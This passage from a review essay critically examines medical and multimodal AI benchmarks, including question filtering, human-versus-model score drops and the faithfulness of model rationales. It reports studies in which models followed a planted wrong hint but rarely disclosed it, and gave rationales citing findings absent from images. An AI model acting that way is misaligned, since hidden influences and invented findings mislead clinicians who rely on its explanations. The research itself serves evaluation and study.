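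For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the text typically made the correct answer about three times as probable. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the text made the correct answer less probable, but mirage-like responses were still common. Ben-Levi and colleagues attribute those responses to false pictures, though they call this a hypothesis and their evidence correlational. None of the probes shows what such a picture would contain, and a model can also give the same wrong or lucky answer twice because that answer is its default. Testing the hypothesis would require changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

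### Deleting every question that a model can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose to repair existing tests by removing the questions that don't need the image. Their procedure, B-Clean, first gives every model under comparison the whole test without images. It then deletes each question that at least one model answered correctly, and the models take the remaining questions with the images restored. An optional step, which they skipped, also deletes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer.

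They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Questions left | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| Share deleted | 77.0% | 74.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1, before and after | 61.5%, 15.4% | 65.5%, 41.1% | 76.0%, 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | 63.5%, 22.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% |
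| Gemini 3 Pro, before and after | 68.8%, 23.2% | 77.8%, 52.3% | 81.0%, 72.8% |

It is tempting to conclude that three-quarters of each test can be answered without looking and that the low scores on the rest are the models' true ability to read images. Neither follows. A five-option question survives three independent random guessers only if all of them miss it. The share deleted would be

1 − (4/5)³ = 49%

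even if no question gave anything away. With ten such guessers it would be 89%. The more models take part, the smaller the "clean" test becomes.

If some questions contain clues to their answers, the models should tend to get the same ones right. On MicroVQA, the three models answered 456, 468 and 335 questions correctly without images. If their successes had been unrelated, about 219 questions would have survived deletion, close to the actual 240. Most of the deletions there may therefore reflect luck, or cues that worked for only one model. On MedXpertQA-MM, the same calculation predicts 354 survivors, but there were 514, so the models' successes overlapped more. Clues in the text that all three could use would produce that pattern.

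GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. Luck alone would produce a score that low about one time in twenty. A more likely reason is that the filter kept only questions GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without the image. If the model ignored the images and gave the same answers again, it would score 0%. The score to expect from ignoring the images is therefore somewhere between 0% and 20%, depending on how much the model's answers vary from one run to the next.

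The filter also keeps the hardest questions. With the images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered about 75% of the MicroVQA questions the filter removed, compared with 15% of the ones it kept. Some of the remaining questions probably have especially tempting wrong options, and a few may have the wrong option marked as correct. The filter is likely to keep those mismarked questions, since good models will be marked wrong on them.

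Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered scores are not absolute measures and recommend using them only to compare the models that took part in the filtering. Even these comparisons have problems. A model that declines to answer without an image causes few deletions, so questions it would have answered from the text can remain unless another model removes them. The changes in ranking are also slight. GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM by two points, or about ten questions, and fell behind it on MMMU-Pro by about five questions.

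A second run without images on the surviving questions would supply the missing baseline. If GPT-5.1 scored 12% on that run, its 15.4% with images would mean that the images had hardly helped, whereas a score of 3% would mean that they had helped on roughly one surviving question in eight. Researchers could also filter the questions with one group of models and test another, so that a model's own unlucky guesses would no longer affect which questions it is tested on.

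## How often does a correct answer come with a flawed rationale?

Models usually explain their answers, and researchers can check the explanation, or rationale, without altering the question. In 2024, physicians found flaws in the rationales for 35.5% of the image questions that GPT-4V had answered correctly. That model is now old, and nobody graded the physicians' own explanations for comparison. In newer studies, researchers mostly test whether the rationale influenced the answer.

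A rationale can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a model correctly answers "pneumothorax" to the invented chest X-ray question.

| Fault | Example | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Medically wrong | "Air only gets around a lung when a rib is broken" | Experts grade the rationale |
| Cites a finding that is not there | "The X-ray shows a broken rib", when all the ribs are intact | Someone compares the rationale with the case and the image |
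| Did not produce the answer (unfaithful) | "The X-ray shows the edge of the collapsed lung", when the model chose D because a note in the prompt recommended it | Researchers add or remove a possible cause, or edit the written reasoning, and see whether the answer changes |

A rationale can have several of these faults at once. An expert can find the first two by reading it, but not the third, because every sentence of an unfaithful rationale may be true.

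### Physicians grade GPT-4V

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V on 207 NEJM Image Challenge questions from 2020 to 2024. They asked it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties, then used the journal's answers and explanations to mark each part of GPT-4V's responses as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

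GPT-4V got 81.6% of the questions right and the physicians got 77.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the physicians could look things up, they got 95.2%. The table shows how many of GPT-4V's 169 correct answers had a flaw in each part of the rationale, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Part of the rationale | Correct answers with a flaw | Agreement between two graders (kappa) |
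|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | 27.2% (46) | 0.47 |
| Medical knowledge | 8.9% (15) | 0.56 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% (21) | 0.70 |
| Any part | 35.5% (60) | |

The three parts total 82 flaws in 60 answers, so some answers had more than one. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not attribute two skin lesions, seen from different angles, to the same disease. In another, it chose the right answer without giving a sound reason to exclude a similar eye condition.

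The 35.5% figure does not show how serious the flaws were, because the grade "partially correct" covers rationales that miss minor details and the figure does not separate these from serious mistakes. The prompt also ended with "Please be concise", which encourages a model to leave details out.

The rate also depends on who grades the rationales. In the main analysis, only one physician graded each question. The kappa values come from the 34 general internal medicine cases, which a second grader also checked. Agreement was lowest for image descriptions, which also had the most flaws. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws (a rank correlation of 0.92). Jin and colleagues suggest that finding flaws may take the same ability as answering the questions. If so, the weaker graders missed some flaws and the true rate is higher.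 But each specialty had only one grader, so the correlation could also arise because GPT-4V's rationales were worse in some specialties.

### Rationales from newer models

In their sixth test, Gu and colleagues read the reasoning of 2025 models and describe three patterns. Some correct answers came with false explanations, including descriptions of features that were not in the image. In other cases, the model misread the image at the start and its later reasoning reinforced the mistake. Some models also wrote orderly steps, such as a description of each region of the image, that did little to help them reach the right answer. The preprint's examples show that these faults still occur, but it does not report how often.

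In the same test, an instruction to reason step by step lowered the accuracy of every model on the NEJM questions and VQA-RAD except o4-mini, which gained two to five percentage points. Gu and colleagues think o4-mini benefited because it is a smaller model. Several of the other models already reason before they answer, so the instruction may have added little for them, but o4-mini does too, so this doesn't explain its gain.

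The accuracy results are weak evidence for Gu and colleagues' conclusion that rationales often have no functional link to the answer. If the instruction consistently lowered accuracy, it must have changed some answers. The extra text is one possible cause, and bad reasoning that leads a model to a wrong answer does have a functional link to that answer.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians rate GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 health questions from an internet forum. In 150 ratings per model, the physicians flagged an invented fact once for Claude and never for the other two models. The task is hardly comparable to the one on which GPT-4V did far worse, because these models wrote short replies to patients without having to interpret an image or choose an option, and the physicians had no official explanation to check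 the replies against. Agreement among the physicians was moderate.

Wrong answers offer some indirect evidence about which part of the reasoning fails. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorts 928 wrong diagnoses from seven older models by cause, with high agreement between raters (kappa 0.86). It attributes none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors to missing knowledge, 55% to misinterpreting an important clue, and 39% to ignoring one. GPT-4V's flaws had a similar distribution, with its medical knowledge more reliable than its reading of the evidence.

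### A correct diagnosis after a poor list of alternatives

Before settling on a diagnosis, a physician normally makes a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested this step separately in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They gave 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, 29 published cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, among other topics.

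Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reported in its press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that all the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. It also claimed that every model failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, but the paper describes the failure rates only as "often exceeding 0.80".

A failure here does not mean a useless list. The questions asked the model to select every option that applied, and it failed if it missed one correct option or included one wrong one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each of them correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole list right with a probability of

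0.85¹⁰ = 0.20

and so fails 80% of the time. A question about the final diagnosis, which presumably has a single correct answer, is much easier to get fully right.

The paper's own summary score shows that at least some of the lists were partly right. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the five types of question as a five-cornered shape and divided its area by that of a perfect model's shape. If a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies in order around the shape, this works out as

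score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

GPT-5 and Grok 4 each scored 0.78. A model with 20% accuracy on differential diagnosis and perfect accuracy on everything else would score only (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.68. It would need at least 45% on differential diagnosis to reach 0.78. Either these two models failed less often than the press release claims, or the score includes credit for partly correct lists, although the methods section describes only all-or-nothing marking.

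Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rate cannot confirm this, because a list with too many diseases counts as a failure, as does one with too few. No clinicians worked through the cases for comparison, and a single medical student marked each response. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so the results may understate what the newer models can do.

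Differential diagnosis also comes earlier in the case, when the model has less information. A physician might leave a disease off the first list and still recognise it when the laboratory results arrive. A model that does the same hasn't necessarily taken a shortcut, though its correct final diagnosis doesn't show that it could have managed the earlier steps.

### Planting a hint

Researchers have to alter the written reasoning or the question to find out whether a rationale is unfaithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on general reasoning tests, lists the usual methods: cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it, paraphrasing it, and planting a hint in the question to see whether the reasoning mentions using it.

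Afolabi and colleagues added hints, some right and some wrong, to 100 MedQA questions, using lines such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B."

| Model | Chose the wrong option named in the hint | Drop in accuracy with a wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

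The hint must have caused most of these wrong answers, since the models had answered most of the same questions correctly without it. Yet GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their rationales. Claude mentioned it about half the time but still followed it about as often as the others. A program searched the rationales for references to the hint and could have missed subtle ones, so the true rates of mention may be somewhat higher.

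Following the hint may be reasonable, since the line states the answer as a fact and a student who found it printed on an exam paper might well trust it too. The problem is that a physician who read only the rationale would not learn why the model had chosen that option.

Researchers disagree about how much such an omission proves. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) states one position in its title. A reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argues in its subtitle that written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. For example, a model might read the hint, look for medical reasons to support option B, and choose B because it found some. Its rationale would be incomplete, but the reasons in it would have contributed to the answer. This defence is less convincing when the hint is wrong and the model had just rejected the same option.

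The experiment is also weak evidence about correct answers under ordinary conditions. When the hint was right, all three models scored 99% or 100%. GPT-5 had scored 92% on the unaltered questions in another part of the study, so only about eight of its correct answers depended on the hint. It would probably have got the rest right without the hint, and a rationale that leaves out an unnecessary hint is not misleading.

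### Removing the evidence that the model cites

In a second experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with "[REDACTED]" and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

The researchers removed facts from the case. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review that calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning, mistakenly describes this as removing the model's reasoning steps. The experiment shows whether the model needed a particular fact to reach its answer, and in a typical exam case the model often shouldn't need that fact.

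One of the questions describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair, and white blood cells that contain large pockets of microbes. These findings suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. A good physician could still make the diagnosis if the question left out the silver hair, even though the hair is evidence for it. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one item at a time gives only a lower bound on that item's influence.

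They also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, and they take this as likely evidence of unfaithful rationales. The numbers don't support this. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models, by one to five points, so the removals must have spoiled more answers than they rescued. The opposite impression comes from comparing two rates with different denominators:

- The damage rate is the share of removals that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, among questions the model first got right.
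- The rescue rate is the share that turned a wrong answer into a correct one, among questions the model first got wrong.

GPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Its damage rate was 28 points lower than its rescue rate, and its accuracy fell by 2 points. Those figures imply a damage rate of about 5% and a rescue rate of about 33%. Per 100 questions, that is

0.05 × 92 ≈ 5 answers spoiled, and 0.33 × 8 ≈ 3 rescued

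Some of the rescues may also be random changes of answer, which a second run of the unaltered questions would have revealed.

### Editing the question and the written reasoning

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues tested the link from the question to the rationale and the link from the rationale to the answer. They used 14 models and 200 questions from each of four medical datasets.

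To test the link from question to rationale, they made small clinical edits to the questions, such as changing "acute" to "chronic", "reports fever" to "does not report fever", or the patient's age or sex. They then checked whether the rationale mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed. The table covers the eleven open models, for which they had the full reasoning. Two of its cells are calculated from the published totals.

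| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale mentioned the edit | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Rationale did not mention it | 16.6% | 72.9% |

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* reports as its main result that the rationale is disconnected from the evidence in 72.9% of cases. In one example, a question about acute mountain sickness was changed to one about chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute form in its rationale and gave the same drug.

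Most cases are harder to judge. Two physicians reviewed 197 edited questions and never agreed that a different option had clearly become correct. Keeping the original answer was therefore usually right, and a good rationale may leave out a detail that doesn't affect the answer. A physician treating a fracture might have no reason to mention that the patient no longer reports a fever. Xu and colleagues concede that their count cannot show whether a model considered the new fact and dismissed it without saying so.

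The 16.6% more strongly suggests unfaithful rationales, because in these cases the answer changed after the edit but the rationale did not mention the new fact. They make up 85% of all the cases where the answer changed, but two of the eleven models seem to account for roughly half of them. One of those two, Meditron-7B, got only 24% of the original questions right.

To test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, Xu and colleagues cut the reasoning in half, deleted or reordered steps, replaced a decisive word, or inserted filler, then had the model continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points for 11 of the 14 models. However, the models could still see the question, so they could have ignored the damaged reasoning and solved the problem again. Asking for an answer without any written reasoning avoids that problem, and nine open models did about as well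 without step-by-step reasoning as with it (the median difference was 0.4 points).

Xu and colleagues call a rationale "decorative" if it does not produce the answer. Calling a rationale unfaithful is a stronger criticism, because it also means that the rationale misdescribes what did produce the answer. A decorative rationale may help a reader check the answer. Suppose a model recognises Chediak-Higashi syndrome immediately and then lists the silver hair and abnormal blood cells. The list did not produce the diagnosis, but it gives a physician accurate reasons to accept it.

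Whether the written reasoning affects the answer also depends on the question. In Wang, Holmes and colleagues' physics exam, Gemini 1.5 Pro did far better on calculations once it had to solve the problem first, so the written steps must have contributed to many of its answers. Most medical exam questions require recognition more than calculation, and a model can often recognise a disease without writing anything down. The open models in Xu and colleagues' study are also small (7 to 14 billion parameters), so their results may not apply to the models that now lead medical benchmarks.

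### Does a bad rationale reveal a shortcut?

If a model describes something that is not in the image and still picks the right disease, that description cannot be a sound reason for the answer. The answer may have come from a cue elsewhere in the question. GPT-4V's 46 faulty image descriptions are consistent with this explanation, because models can answer many NEJM questions without the image and will also describe images they were never given.

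But a sound decision can come with a flawed explanation. A dermatologist may recognise a rash at a glance and then, when asked for reasons, list the textbook signs, including one that this patient doesn't have. The diagnosis would still rest on what the dermatologist saw. GPT-4V could similarly have used the image to choose the disease and then described the image badly.

A flawed rationale is evidence of a shortcut only to the extent that flaws are more common with shortcut answers than with sound ones. If flaws appeared in the rationales for 50% of shortcut answers and 30% of sound ones, finding one would multiply the odds of a shortcut by 50/30, or about 1.7. That would justify a closer look, but little more. Neither rate can be calculated from the grading studies, because they do not independently establish which correct answers came from shortcuts.

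Combining the grading of rationales with the image tests would help. Researchers could remove the image and re-ask the questions that GPT-4V answered correctly despite describing the image wrongly. If its answers stayed the same more often than on questions with accurate descriptions, a faulty description would be a useful sign that the model had not needed the image. Replacing the image with one of another disease among the answer choices would then show whether the model used the image anyway. Studying the models' internal activity could also help, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study that altered this activity to see which parts caused the answer.

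A good rationale doesn't prove that the model reasoned soundly either. Models that followed a wrong hint usually explained their choice without mentioning the hint, and a physician would have had to know the right answer already to notice the problem. A false finding in a rationale can do harm even when the diagnosis is correct and the model reached it properly. A doctor who reads that the woman with the pneumothorax also has a broken rib may order another scan or treat an injury she doesn't have.

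## Do physicians and students lose marks under the same changes?

A model's drop in score on altered questions is evidence against human-level ability only to the extent that it exceeds the drop of competent people on the same questions. Medical students typically score 10 to 20 percentage points lower when the answer options are removed. The FreeMedQA experiment gave both people and models questions with and without options, and the models lost more marks. For NOTA replacement, the human figures come from different questions than the models' figures, so the comparison is much rougher.

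### How options help and mislead people

Cueing is positive when the options lead an examinee to a correct answer they could not have produced, and negative when a wrong option draws them away from a correct answer they would have given. With the invented chest X-ray question, one student might recognise the word "pneumothorax" without being able to recall it. Another might have written "pneumothorax" but choose pulmonary embolism after seeing it on the list.

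van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, measured both effects in 375 medical students at Leiden in the Netherlands. The students answered 24 or 25 questions twice, once by choosing an option and once by writing one to four words. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to write first and half to choose first. The scores below come from whichever format a student took first, and the cueing rates from the students who wrote first.

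| | First-year course | Second-year course |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with options | 71.2% | 70.0% |
| Average score without options | 57.0% | 51.6% |
| Difference in points | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Right only with options (positive cueing, median student) | 20.0% of questions | 20.8% |
| Right only without options (negative cueing, median student) | 4.0% of questions | 4.2% |

The options thus helped about five times as often as they misled. This ratio varied a lot between questions. On one question, 38.5% of a group wrote the right answer but chose a wrong option.

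Some of the positive cueing is luck, which van Wijk and colleagues could not separate out. The second-year students missed 48.4% of the questions when they had to write the answers. If they guessed blindly among four options on those questions, they would get a quarter of them right. That is 12% of all questions, more than half of the 20.8% in the table.

The order of the formats also affected scores. First-year students averaged 72.3% on written answers if they had already seen the options and 57.0% if they wrote first, presumably because they remembered the options. The difference between the two groups' cueing rates shows this order effect, although the paper's abstract presents it as a difference between question formats. Each person should therefore see only one version of a question, but a model can answer both if each is sent in a separate request.

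Earlier studies found gaps of a similar size. Van Wijk and colleagues describe three British studies by Sam and colleagues. In one, third-year students averaged 69.7% with answer options and 52.4% without. In another, older students taking a pathology test had median scores of 80% with options and 72% without. In the third, scores across 20 medical schools were 21% higher with options. Sam and colleagues also found that random guessing could not explain all of the difference. *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* cites older research in which cueing gave an 11-point advantage.

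A recent meta-analysis, *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026), pooled six groups of students from three studies and at first found no significant difference between the formats. After Sher and colleagues removed one study, in which students had scored higher without answer options, the remaining groups scored 0.86 standard deviations lower without them (95% interval 0.70 to 1.01). Given the spread of scores in Leiden, that difference is about 12 to 19 points.

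Dropping a study because its result differs from the rest is risky, even when the researchers planned such a check in advance, as these did. But this study was also open to doubt because its investigators had marked the written answers by hand, and Sher and colleagues rated the risk of biased marking as high. Lenient marking could hide a loss of marks or even turn it into a gain, just as an overly strict LLM judge could exaggerate a model's loss.

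The size of the loss also depends on who takes the test. In 1979, Newble and colleagues gave students and doctors intern-level tests with and without answer options. Everyone scored higher with options, but the gap was larger for junior and weaker students than for competent doctors. Guessing explains part of this difference, since people who know less have more questions to guess on. If developers want to compare a model with experienced doctors, it should therefore lose no more marks than those doctors do. Comparing it with students sets an easier standard.

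### The same questions for people and models

In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built FreeMedQA, a set of medical questions that each have a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Without the options, scores fell by an average of 39.43 percentage points for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, and by 22.29% for people.

If both figures are in points, the human loss was more than half as large as the models' loss, so reporting only the 39 points would greatly overstate how much of the loss is specific to AI. The 17-point difference is still substantial. But the abstract calls only the models' decline "absolute", so the human figure might be relative. For people who scored 70% with options, a relative loss of 22.29% would be about 16 points, close to the results from Leiden. The gap between the models and people would then be wider than 17 points.

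The abstract does not specify who the human examinees were, how Singh and colleagues recruited them or who graded their answers. If the examinees were students, Newble's results suggest that experienced doctors would have lost fewer marks, which would make the models look worse by comparison. If a person marked the human answers and a program marked the models' answers, some of the difference could come from the marking. The abstract's p-value (0.000013) appears to apply to the models' own drop, not to the difference between models and people.

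Singh and colleagues also hid more and more of the stem while leaving the options in place. With the whole stem hidden, the models averaged 6.70 points above chance on the multiple-choice version, and GPT-4o scored 37.34%. The models' open-ended scores fell to nearly zero, as they should with no case or options to work from.

If each question had four options, GPT-4o scored about 12 points above chance, while the other two models averaged about 29%, only four points above chance. Most of the average effect would then come from GPT-4o. It could have used some clue in the options or remembered the list of options from its training data. Either would raise its multiple-choice score only on questions it could not already answer from the case, so the test does not show that 12 points of its ordinary score come from such clues.

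The abstract reports no human score with the stem hidden, and students who have practised for exams might beat chance too. The closest human result comes from Griot and colleagues' exam on the invented organ, where physicians scored close to chance and models scored far above it. Models may therefore find cues that people miss, at least in questions written by a language model.

### Questions that work without options

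A fair comparison also needs questions that make sense without a list of options. In *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test*, Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) took 100 questions that NBME had already used in the US licensing exam. They removed the options and changed the last line, for example from "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis" to "what is the most likely diagnosis".

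Three physicians then read a sample of the written answers and rejected the questions that had become ambiguous. For example, if a question asks for the best next step in diagnosis and lists five laboratory tests, the examinee knows to name a laboratory test. Without the list, a scan or a biopsy might be just as defensible. Mee and colleagues then analysed 71 of the 100 questions.

Each examinee in a real internal medicine exam received two of the questions with options and two different ones without, so nobody saw the same question twice. On average, 176 people answered each open-ended question. Two nurse practitioners and two physician assistants marked every answer independently, and the physicians decided when they disagreed. The open-ended versions were generally harder and took much longer to answer. Because the examinees were trying to pass a course, it is hard to attribute the result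 to a lack of effort, as one might with the practice exam in Leiden.

Unsuitable questions may explain part of the much larger drops in Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment, which kept every question. GPT-5.6 Luna missed 23.5% of the MedQA questions without their options, less than the 29% of questions that Mee and colleagues left out of their analysis. MedQA is a different set, and Luna surely made some real mistakes. But if a similar share of MedQA is unsuited to the format, many of Luna's misses could be reasonable answers to unclear questions.

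Raw drops also hide how many questions there were to recover. Luna lost 18.2 points on MedQA, almost exactly as many as the second-year students in Leiden, though it missed far fewer questions without options. A better comparison is the share of those misses that the options put right, after subtracting any answers that they spoiled:

share recovered = (score with options − score without) / (100% − score without)

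An examinee who gains only by blind guessing recovers the chance share, which is 25% with four options. The last two rows of the table come from Bajwa and colleagues' experiment, in which physicians marked the open-ended answers.

| Examinee | Without options | With options | Share of misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year students, Leiden | 57.0% | 71.2% | 33% |
| Second-year students, Leiden | 51.6% | 70.0% | 38% |
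| GPT-5.6 Luna, MedQA | 76.5% | 94.7% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1, MMLU-Pro | 80.9% | 86.4% | 29% (9 of 31) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 88.9% | 90.7% | 17% (3 of 18) |

By this measure, the options helped Luna about twice as much as they helped the students. Luna may recognise many answers it cannot produce. It may also have used the options to work out which of several defensible answers the examiner wanted. The Leiden students would have needed that help less, because their teachers had written or revised the questions to work without options.

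The results for DeepSeek and Gemini favour the second explanation. Their prompt asked for a diagnosis in words that made sense without a list of options. With the options, the two models got right no larger a share of the questions they had missed without them than the students did. However, both models could search the web, and with up to ten options per question, guessing alone would get only about 10% of the missed questions right.

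The marking needs as much care as the questions. Mee and colleagues mention a later system, based on a language model, whose marks for these open-ended answers agreed with human marks 98% of the time on average. Its developers trained it on a sample of the examinees' answers, which show the many ways people phrase a correct response, whereas Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge had only the answer key.

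### Students and "none of the above"

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare the effect of NOTA replacement on models with older research on students. They tested 28 models on questions from MMLU, which covers many subjects besides medicine, and report that scores fell by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" became the correct answer. They did not test people, but cite DiBattista and colleagues, whose students averaged 61.4% on ordinary questions and 41.8% when "none of the above" was correct.

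| | Ordinary questions | NOTA correct | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (DiBattista and colleagues) | 61.4% | 41.8% | 19.6 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 25.1 | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.1% | 60.3% | 29.8 | 33% |

Both models lost more points than the students, but they also started from higher scores. As a share of the starting score, the students' loss falls between those of the two models. DeepSeek-V3's loss is below the stated range of 30% to 50% on either measure. The students' relative loss of 32% is also within the range in Bedi and colleagues' medical experiment, which ran from just under 10% for DeepSeek-R1 to 47% for Llama. These results show that a loss of about a third is not unusual for people, but they don't show that models and students are equally good at rejecting every listed answer, because the questions differ in subject and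 difficulty.

Tam and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models cannot systematically evaluate and reject all the options. By the same reasoning, DiBattista's students couldn't either, but few teachers would conclude that from a 20-point drop. Tam and colleagues also mention a similar habit in eyewitnesses, who tend to pick someone from a police line-up even when they should identify nobody.

The experiment includes a control that most others lack. In a second version of each question, "None of the above" replaced a distractor and the correct answer stayed on the list. Scores on this version stayed close to the originals and fell only in the version without the correct answer, so the phrase alone does little to lower them.

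Tam and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on pairs of good and bad answers to questions where "none of the above" (NOTA) was correct and questions where it was a distractor. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where NOTA was correct but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was a distractor. The model probably became more likely to choose NOTA in general, as well as somewhat better at telling when it applied. Students also adjust to their examiners' habits, so a human comparison should account for how often the examinees have seen such questions.

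Even the wording of the correct option affects scores. GPT-4o-mini scored 37.6% when that option read "Answer not found" and 49.4% when it stated that none of the options was correct. The gap between people and models may be no bigger than this roughly 12-point difference, so both should get the same wording.

Tam and colleagues tried to avoid questions on which a remaining option is defensible. In one of their examples, the correct answer to a question about an unborn animal is "a fetus". If NOTA replaces it, "an embryo", the stage just before, becomes a tempting choice. GPT-4o screened the questions for such problems, and people checked a sample of 200. The paper reports that they agreed with GPT-4o 72.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. These figures cannot both be right, because kappa removes the agreement expected by chance and so cannot exceed the raw agreement rate. It is therefore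 uncertain how well the screening worked.

A matched comparison would not need new questions. Students could take an exam that mixed questions from both of Tam and colleagues' versions. This exam would not have the giveaway pattern that kept Wang and colleagues from testing people on their altered physics exam.

### Changed cases and missing images

Human results for the other alterations are harder to compare with model results. Gourabathina and colleagues gave altered cases to both medical students and models, but measured changes in their decisions rather than accuracy. The radiologists who scored lower than Asadi and colleagues' text-only model could see the X-rays, so their scores do not show how well a radiologist would guess without them.

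*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* tests whether the questions that are hard for people are also hard for GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, using 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. It also compares the models' answers with and without the images. To compare people with the models under the same change, people would also need to answer the image questions without the images.

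The table brings together the human comparisons for each alteration. "Not checked" means that a comparison may exist.

| Alteration | People and models on the same altered questions? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Options withheld | Yes, by Singh and colleagues | People's scores fell by 22.29% and models' by 39.43 points |
| Key replaced by NOTA | No, only students on other questions, cited by Tam and colleagues | Students lost 19.6 points, DeepSeek-V3 25.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 29.8 |
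| Stem withheld | No human result in the FreeMedQA abstract | Models averaged 6.70 points above chance |
| Gender, tone or form of the case changed | Yes, by Gourabathina and colleagues | No measure of accuracy, and different measures for different edits |
| Questions about an invented organ | Yes, by Griot and colleagues | Physicians scored 27% and models 64% |
| Options shuffled or distractors replaced | Not checked | |
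| Distracting detail added | Not checked | |
| Familiar pattern made misleading (mARC-QA) | Not checked | |
| Image withheld or swapped | Not checked | |
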